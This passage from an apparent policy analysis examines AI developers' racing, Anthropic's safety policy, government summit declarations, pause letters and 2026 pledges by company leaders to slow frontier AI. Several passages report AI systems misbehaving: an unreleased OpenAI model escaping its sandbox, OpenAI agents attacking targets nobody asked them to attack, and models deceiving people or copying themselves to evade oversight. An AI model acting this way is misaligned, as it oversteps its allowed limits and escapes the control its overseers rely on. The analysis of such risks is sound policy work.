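But it is unclear how much the latest delay hurt Anthropic. The company had been facing mounting criticism from safety researchers (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026), so it had other reasons to act. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

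### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, soon after admitting that a threshold was becoming hard to rule out. Both sides agree that the company expected the old promise to become burdensome, and Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. They disagree about whether it would accept that burden if its rivals did too, and the timing of the rewrite does not settle this.

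The best test would be a case where every close rival had shown strong safeguards and Anthropic's were not ready. Defenders would have evidence for their view if the company then held back a finished model until its safeguards were ready, even as it lost customers. The critics' view would be supported if it changed the definition of "highly capable" again or decided that one rival's evidence was not quite strong enough.

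Short of that, Anthropic could state in each Risk Report whether any of the appendix scenarios applied and why, and let an outside reviewer check the reasoning. Publishing the evidence would be harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from getting information that could speed up their work. Anthropic also used to promise complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but Version 3.4 promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal cuts.

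Anthropic's promise to match its competitors takes effect only if it has strong evidence about their safety, and they have the same commercial reasons to withhold that evidence. An outside evaluator with access to several companies could confirm that each had adequate safeguards without sharing their research secrets.

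## Declarations between governments

Anthropic's promise to match its competitors depends on what every close rival does, and some of those rivals may be abroad. Governments are better placed than companies to deal with foreign rivals because they can regulate their own developers and negotiate with one another. Since November 2023 they have issued declarations at four AI summits, along with several narrower texts about weapons. None of the summit declarations mentions a race or limits how fast or how far AI may advance.

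| Summit | Who signed | Closest thing to a limit | What governments wanted more quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None, though developers of powerful models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | Understanding of the risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China signed neither text | A plan to identify thresholds of severe risk | The science of AI safety |
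| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the US or Britain, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | Progress towards the UN's development goals |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, including the US, Britain, China and Russia, and two international organisations | None | Adoption of AI |

### Bletchley: a shared worry

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, from the most capable models. The United States and China both signed it, so each knew that the other would admit the danger in public.

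The signatories also noted that AI was changing rapidly and that investment was accelerating, and they concluded that understanding the risks was urgent. The declaration does not mention the alternative of delaying development until the risks are better understood.

They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which could differ by country. Suppose developer A is American and developer B is Chinese. If neither government made its developer run the two-month safety test, both would still be complying.

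A smaller group went further. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day, records support for bringing governments and developers together on testing. The supporters were ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Joint testing could show rivals how careful each of them is, but China, America's main rival, was not in the group.

### Seoul: thresholds without consequences

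The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it along with a statement of intent on safety science and a longer statement by ministers.

The ministers came closer to limiting AI capability than those at any other summit. They planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

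The ministers did not agree on what should happen when a model crossed a threshold, although the companies at the same summit had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not control. The ministers' only deadline was an "ambition" to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

### Why the United States and Britain declined the Paris text

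The French government changed the summit's theme from safety to "action". According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Britain had capped its summit at 100 people, whereas France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The larger guest list made consensus harder but suited France's aim of attracting investment, and France announced more than €109 billion in commitments.

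The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of signatories, deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy and development. It still calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praises the two earlier summits, so CSIS slightly overstates the change in suggesting that safety had disappeared from the official documents. However, the statement no longer discusses catastrophic harm from frontier models. The signatories also wanted to avoid "market concentration", which is a call for more competitors, and that can make a race more dangerous.

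Britain complained that the text was too weak. A spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address hard questions about national security. In the same BBC report, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

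Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reason for not signing the Paris summit declaration. CSIS reports that American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

Nothing in the statement would have slowed AI down, so neither government objected on those grounds. This means that neither their refusal to sign nor China's signature was a decision about whether to race. Some of the people most worried about AI also disliked the text. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

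*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that several other participants in the Bletchley process refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye attended Bletchley and are missing from the list of Paris signatories, but this does not establish that they refused.

### New Delhi: almost everyone signs

The United States and Britain again backed the summit declaration a year later, in New Delhi. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations, so a few may have joined later.

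The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The signatories mostly "take note of" projects such as a charter on access to AI and a playbook for training workers, which commits them to little that they could later violate.

Investment was again prominent. Nolan's (2026) headline for *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* mentioned a $200 billion boost alongside the declaration.

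As at Asilomar, the need for near-unanimity probably favoured general wording. A text that Russia, the United States, Iran and Israel can all endorse is unlikely to require much of any of them. Broad membership does not fully explain the change, because China and the United States had agreed on much stronger language about risk in 2023. The hosts' priorities and the American government had also changed.

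### Institutes and reports that followed

The institutions founded around the summits are the best evidence that the summits changed anything. Founding an institute takes money and staff, so it shows more commitment than a statement alone.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute there, to evaluate the most advanced models (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023). At the Seoul summit in 2024, leaders said they aimed to link such institutes in an international network. The network first met in San Francisco that November, without China.

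The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit, where governments resolved to support international research on frontier safety. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. Yoshua Bengio coordinated the first full edition, which had more than a hundred contributors and came out about a week before the Paris summit. Another edition followed in 2026.

Britain and the United States might well have founded their institutes without a declaration. Britain built its institute out of a taskforce it had set up months before the summit, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI days before the summit. The network and the report seem less likely to have come about without a declaration, because no government could have created them alone.

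The effect on racing is indirect at best. An institute that tests models could reassure developers about their rivals, but only if it gets access in time and shares what it finds. Google gave Britain's institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, and nothing in the Bletchley or Seoul texts required Google to do so sooner.

The institutes' names have also changed with the politics. Days after the Paris summit, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. In June 2025 the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS notes that China announced a counterpart around the time of the summit, although it works somewhat differently from the American and British bodies.

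### Human control of nuclear weapons

Military declarations are narrower, which makes some of them clearer. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers a single decision, which both governments have the power to make.

Both governments probably gave up little by making the statement. The United States had already adopted human control as its policy in 2022, and neither government had shown any wish to let software start a nuclear war. Each also has its own reasons to keep control, whatever the other does. But outsiders cannot check compliance, because both countries keep their command systems secret. The statement may be most useful as reassurance in a crisis, when a government might otherwise suspect that its rival had automated its response.

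Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own targets during a battle would break the first promise but might not break the second, because its attack is only a small part of an operation that a person ordered. Outsiders cannot tell which promise the two governments made until they publish agreed wording.

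### Declarations on military AI and autonomous weapons

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states agree, among other things, to test military AI and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 revision left that out.

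The declaration first appeared at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit produced its own call to action, which both the United States and China supported. At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not. Two months later Xi accepted the same principle with Biden, so China was evidently not objecting to that part of the blueprint. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

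Autonomous weapons are the one area where governments have dealt openly with racing. Asilomar principle 18 had called for avoiding an arms race in them. In December 2023, 152 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that listed an emerging arms race as a concern. A year later, 166 states voted for a further resolution and three voted against. These resolutions are not binding, but the campaign behind them wants a treaty, and the UN Secretary-General asked states to conclude one by 2026.

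Diplomats in Geneva have been drafting possible elements of an agreement under an existing convention on conventional weapons. Their mandate ran up to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft was good enough to start negotiating. But decisions under the convention require consensus, so one military power can block negotiations. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, joined Russia in voting against its successor in late 2025. Formal negotiations had still not opened by then, so a finished treaty in 2026 was already unlikely.

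The Paris summit had produced a similar split. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* describes a separate statement there that called for restrictions on fully autonomous military systems. The United States and Britain declined to sign it.

This record is stronger evidence than the summit texts that declarations do not restrain racing, because states named the arms race as a danger and the largest military powers still resisted rules against it. The resolutions may have led many smaller states to pay the subject more attention, but those states were not the most likely to lead an arms race.

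### How states behaved in 2025 and 2026

Governments went on competing openly. At the Paris summit, Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". She announced that a Commission initiative would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that private companies and investors had pledged.

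The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips both before and after the declarations. It tightened its controls in October 2023, about two weeks before American and Chinese officials signed the Bletchley Declaration. In November 2026, on the Monday before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department placed further limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, remained the best China could buy under licence.

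In October 2025 China announced its own restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It would review exports case by case if they were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. China suspended the rules for a year after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce.

The effect of chip controls on safety is less clear. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but a larger lead would make AI safer only if American developers spent the extra time on safety. The controls may also make the trailing country more reckless, like the players who were behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

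### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Two years later, at a summit in Beijing, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials believed such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

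This is a good reason for a competitor to talk, but it may not make the competition safer, because it concerns what the rival can do rather than how carefully the rival tests.

In September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York before Xi's visit to Washington. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. By the end of the visit, the governments had agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for such incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

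Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese government's announcement the next day, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it "AI". The difference is trivial, but terminology was the easiest part of the agreement to check.

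By November the plan had become more useful. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the dialogue in Shenzhen would cover sharing methods for testing AI, as well as the alert channel. Shared methods would help each government interpret the other's test results, but only if it could see them. However, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the leaders met.

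An alert channel also works only if governments are willing to report their own failures. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control, Beijing would have to weigh the benefit of a warning against the embarrassment and the risk of American retaliation. An attack by a third party would be easier to report, because such an attack harms both countries without embarrassing either.

### Promises that failed and promises nobody made

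No government promised in the summit declarations to spend less, share chips or slow down, and Bletchley's signatories even agreed to consider a "pro-innovation" approach. Because governments never tried to use these declarations to slow AI, the chip controls, the investment and the speeches about winning do not prove that declarations fail to restrain states.

There is some evidence of real failure:

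- The ministers in Seoul wanted proposals for risk thresholds ready for Paris, and the Paris statement has none.
- At Bletchley the governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" cooperation on frontier risks. By New Delhi these risks had dropped out of the declaration.
- Most UN members expressed concern about an arms race in autonomous weapons, but the leading military powers did not agree to limits.

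The first two promises were to study and discuss, so breaking them did not directly speed up AI development. They still matter because a government that breaks a promise that was easy to keep gives its rivals little reason to believe it will keep a harder one.

Nobody proposed a limit, partly because no government could have confirmed that another was keeping one. But if signing a non-binding text had no consequences, governments could have signed a limit and ignored it. They kept limits out, and the United States apparently refused to sign the Paris text because of a few phrases about inclusivity and the environment. Governments seem to believe that signing has some downside, if only because critics at home and abroad can quote the text back at them. That helps explain why no stronger declaration exists, but it is also mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that one would have an effect.

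### Building channels for later agreements

Defenders of the summits argue that the first texts matter less than the contacts they create. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who already know each other should find it easier to judge whether a strange event is an accident or an attack.

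The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a good precedent for non-binding AI declarations. It was not a treaty, but its 35 signatories, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they doubled the notice period, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and accepted inspections on the ground. In 1990 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a binding treaty that limited tanks, artillery and other weapons in Europe. Improved relations under Mikhail Gorbachev explain much of this progress, so the Final Act may not have been the main cause. But it gave diplomats a working system to build on when the politics changed.

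The telephone line between the American and Chinese defence ministries, which the two governments agreed to set up in 2008, is a discouraging precedent. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Using the line was a political choice, and China declined the call when it would have been most useful.

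The Helsinki signatories had a numerical threshold for notifying one another, so other governments could notice when one failed to do so. The AI channel of September 2026 began without a definition of an incident. If the two governments agreed on one, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control, each could at least tell when the other had failed to call.

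## Public calls to pause or slow down, 2023 to 2026

The summit declarations never limited the speed of AI development, but researchers and campaigners have called for such a limit since 2023. At first, no leading company had offered one. In 2026, company employees and then chief executives joined these calls, and some of the executives made such offers.

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked that the pause be "public and verifiable", and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter had 31,810 signatures by 2026.

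The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than its critics often assumed. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the pause would have affected very few developers, and companies could have kept selling existing systems and continued most of their research. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories also wanted new regulators, liability rules and more public money for safety research.

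"Pause Giant AI Experiments" quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signatories agreed and said that point had come.

The pause's threshold would have been hard to verify. The letter covers models "more powerful" than GPT-4 and the institute's FAQ covers "larger" ones, but OpenAI had kept secret GPT-4's size and the computing power used to train it. A rival could not know whether its next model would be larger than GPT-4, and nobody can be sure how powerful a model will be before training it.

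### What developers did in those six months

No leading developer announced a pause. Google released PaLM 2 in May, and Anthropic and Meta released Claude 2 and Llama 2 in July. These models were generally weaker than GPT-4, so the letter did not cover them. Google also announced in May that it was training Gemini. It unveiled Gemini that December and reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks it compared. Google was therefore probably training the kind of model the signatories had asked developers not to train, although it had never agreed to stop.

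OpenAI came closer to doing what the letter asked. Altman told the US Senate in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. But he had complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and there is no sign that the letter led OpenAI to change its schedule. The company was probably following a plan it already had.

At least two signatories ran companies that built competing models. Elon Musk had incorporated xAI on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter came out, and it released its chatbot Grok in November. Emad Mostaque's Stability AI released a language model in April. Neither man clearly went against the letter's wording, because both models were weaker than GPT-4, in Grok's case according to xAI's own tests. But a pause at GPT-4's level would also have given companies that were behind, like theirs, time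 to catch up.

Dario Amodei later argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. In his view, the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for technical research, but it does not address the signatories' other hope, that governments would use the time to write rules.

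### A prohibition instead of a pause

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed.

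The two texts differ in more than severity:

| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until both conditions are met |
| When it would affect companies | Immediately | When their work counts as developing superintelligence |

The pause proposed in 2023 would have ended with time, but under the 2025 statement a company would first have to persuade scientists and the public. The statement does not specify who would judge whether the company had succeeded. It also sets no technical threshold, so a company could keep training larger models and maintain that none of them was an attempt at superintelligence.

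Most signatories of both texts were asking other people to stop and made no promise about their own conduct. This makes the texts weaker restraints on companies than the White House or Seoul commitments. The demand for a ban reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing by September 2026 to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" when it appeared on 28 July 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day later. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

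The employees noted that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This request is easier to support than a pause because it requires nothing of a company today. It could still matter later, since companies that wanted to slow down together would need a way to check on each other.

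Critics accused the signatories of being naive about China and of seeking rules that would favour their employers. The AI Daily Brief also reported the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Each company could stop its own work, but one that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. This complaint applies more to Amodei, who can set Anthropic's schedule, than to an engineer who signed.

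OpenAI did stop some of its work three weeks later. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The escape explains the pause better than the employees' statement does. The chief executives' pledges cannot have caused the pause, because they were not made until September.

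### Four leaders in nine hours

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

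His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so the evaluators could check whether companies kept their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

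Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk responded within about an hour, Altman by early afternoon and Demis Hassabis that evening. Berkowitz also writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That is hard to reconcile with Musk's signature on the 2023 letter, though Musk did not run an established AI developer at the time.

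The table sets out what each of them offered, including two statements from 30 November.

| Leader | Offer or proposal | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Nothing |
| Amodei, September | Limits on the rate of progress | Other companies and government support |
| Altman, 11 September | Openness to slowing down, in a message to staff | Other leading laboratories doing the same |
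| Altman, 12 September | Outside evaluators inside OpenAI | No stated condition, but no date either |
| Hassabis, September | Support for the "direction", with details to be worked out | He offered no action |
| Musk, September | "Dario is right" | He offered no action |
| Amodei, November | A 14-day wait before new frontier models help improve later ones, and a training delay of at least six weeks | Nothing, but Anthropic can end the experiment |
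| Altman and Greg Brockman, November | Limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and shared safety standards | They proposed no limit for OpenAI to adopt alone |

Altman's condition comes from a Bloomberg report relayed by Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He was less guarded in public: *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also thought OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a new law, but he did not promise that it would keep to a slower pace if its rivals sped up.

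Endorsements like these can help if the companies are in an assurance game. After 12 September, each leader knew that the other three had publicly accepted the case for a slower pace. But Aumann's objection still applies, because a leader who planned to race could post the same three words Musk did.

The leaders also had political reasons to speak up. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity, midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. These pressures make it harder to credit any later restraint to the offers themselves, though the offers may still be sincere.

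### Amodei's proposals for a law

By the time of his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei could report that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also asked for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
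- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block their release or further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, like supervisors in a bank.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

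Giving regulators the power to stop an unwilling company is much stronger than a declaration. Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

A voluntary step can fall far short of a proposed rule. Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the law, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. Reuters, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), interpreted the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Suppose a company would otherwise build a new frontier model every 90 days, and cannot start the next until the last is available to help. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 16%, while a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with the previous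 model during the wait. Anthropic also lets its safety and security teams use the new model during that time.

Anthropic made greater sacrifices by delaying the pretraining of its next models and moving dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. It was also moving over 100 more. A company that merely wanted good publicity would be unlikely to reassign some of its most senior capability leads.

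OpenAI's statement that day was less concrete. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman presented human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman explaining that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew. Such a limit could restrain a company if someone else measures that confidence, but if OpenAI measures its own, the limit has the same weakness as the movable thresholds in the Seoul frameworks.

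### Releases, scores and money after September

The best public models kept improving after the September endorsements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Eight days later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable.

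The highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI judged that Fable had beaten the earlier trend, and there is no sign of a slowdown in these scores.

The two companies took different paths on fundraising. Altman said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This disappointed investors who had hoped for a very large offering. He gave the interview the day before Amodei's essay came out, so the decision is not evidence that the essay changed anything. Delaying a stock offering also does not commit OpenAI to delaying a model, because a private company can still raise money and train as fast as it likes.

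Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share, ten weeks after Amodei had called for a slower pace. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had pointed out that Anthropic was preparing for the offering by boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Investors' money can pay for safety work as well as computing power, but new shareholders who paid for a share of that market have a reason to object to long delays.

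Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2.

### Why a few months of releases prove little

Fable 5.2 came out in November, only 58 days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic had probably begun training it before the essay was published, so the essay could at most have affected the last stages of the work. By comparison, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, after further work and testing, though companies may move faster now.

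The lag between training and release can also make restraint hard to see. The public may see no effect from Anthropic's postponed pretraining run until the company releases the resulting model. If the company releases nothing for several months in 2027, the cause could be the postponement, a failed training run or a shortage of chips. A gap in releases would therefore be weak evidence of restraint, just as frequent releases are weak evidence of racing.

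The promises are also hard to verify. Amodei wrote that progress under pacing would "still seem fast", and Altman thought it should be "slower than it otherwise could be". If OpenAI's best model gains 14 points in a year, Altman can say it would have gained 20 without the extra safety work, and outsiders cannot check that claim.

More useful evidence would come from inside the companies. Embedded evaluators could report when each training run started, how much computing power it used and whether managers postponed it for safety reasons. They could also see whether employees who moved to safety work stayed there. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned Huamani and Chan that such auditing would remain voluntary and under company control until companies publish firm commitments. Rivals would get little reassurance from an evaluator who could see a training schedule but not publish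 it.

### Competition with China

Amodei conceded in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers that have not slowed will overtake them. He later said this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every American developer copied Anthropic's six-week delay and Chinese developers did not, the Americans would lose between an eighth and a quarter of their lead.

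If Anthropic waits and OpenAI does not, America's lead over China stays about the same, but Anthropic loses ground to its American competitors. Competition with China is therefore a stronger objection to a long joint slowdown than to a short pause by one company.

Some opponents reject any slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, spent 12 September promoting the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), President Trump also thought pacing would give China an advantage, and two days later he declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

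Amodei's main reply is that the United States can protect its lead by restricting chip exports, then spend some of it on safety. He also argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. For an agreement with China itself, he ranked the options from most to least feasible:

1. Ban narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
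2. Test models for dangerous abilities before release.
3. Limit the speed at which AI improves itself.
4. Slow or pause AI development as a whole.

He compared the third option to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles, whereas a government could hide an AI research programme in an ordinary data centre. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought coordination between companies and governments across countries was currently "highly unrealistic". She suggested that governments could instead hold companies responsible for the risks they create and limit their access to electricity and water.

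### Pressure from investors

Amodei once thought almost nobody could overcome investors' opposition to restrictions on AI. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said he had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against" him whenever he proposed even slight ones. He wanted safety measures that would slow the technology little or not at all. His position in late 2026 was bolder, but it still ruled out a general pause.

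Investors did not punish the delay he announced in November, even though Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price the week before. They may have believed that a safer company would face fewer disasters and fewer hostile laws. But they might respond differently to a year-long delay, especially if OpenAI released a better model in the meantime.

### Competition law

American competition law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new models could count as restricting output. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

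Within days of the September endorsements, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Their complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers would have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, since rivals may lawfully reach the same decision separately. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to stop executives from making clear promises to each other.

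Companies' voluntary promises about development speed look more like an illegal agreement among competitors the more specific and mutual they are. A vague endorsement is legally safer but gives rivals less reassurance. Sharing safety tests or admitting outside evaluators is probably less legally risky than agreeing on release dates.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and argued for structuring safety talks differently. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few powerful companies in one country setting limits for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver".

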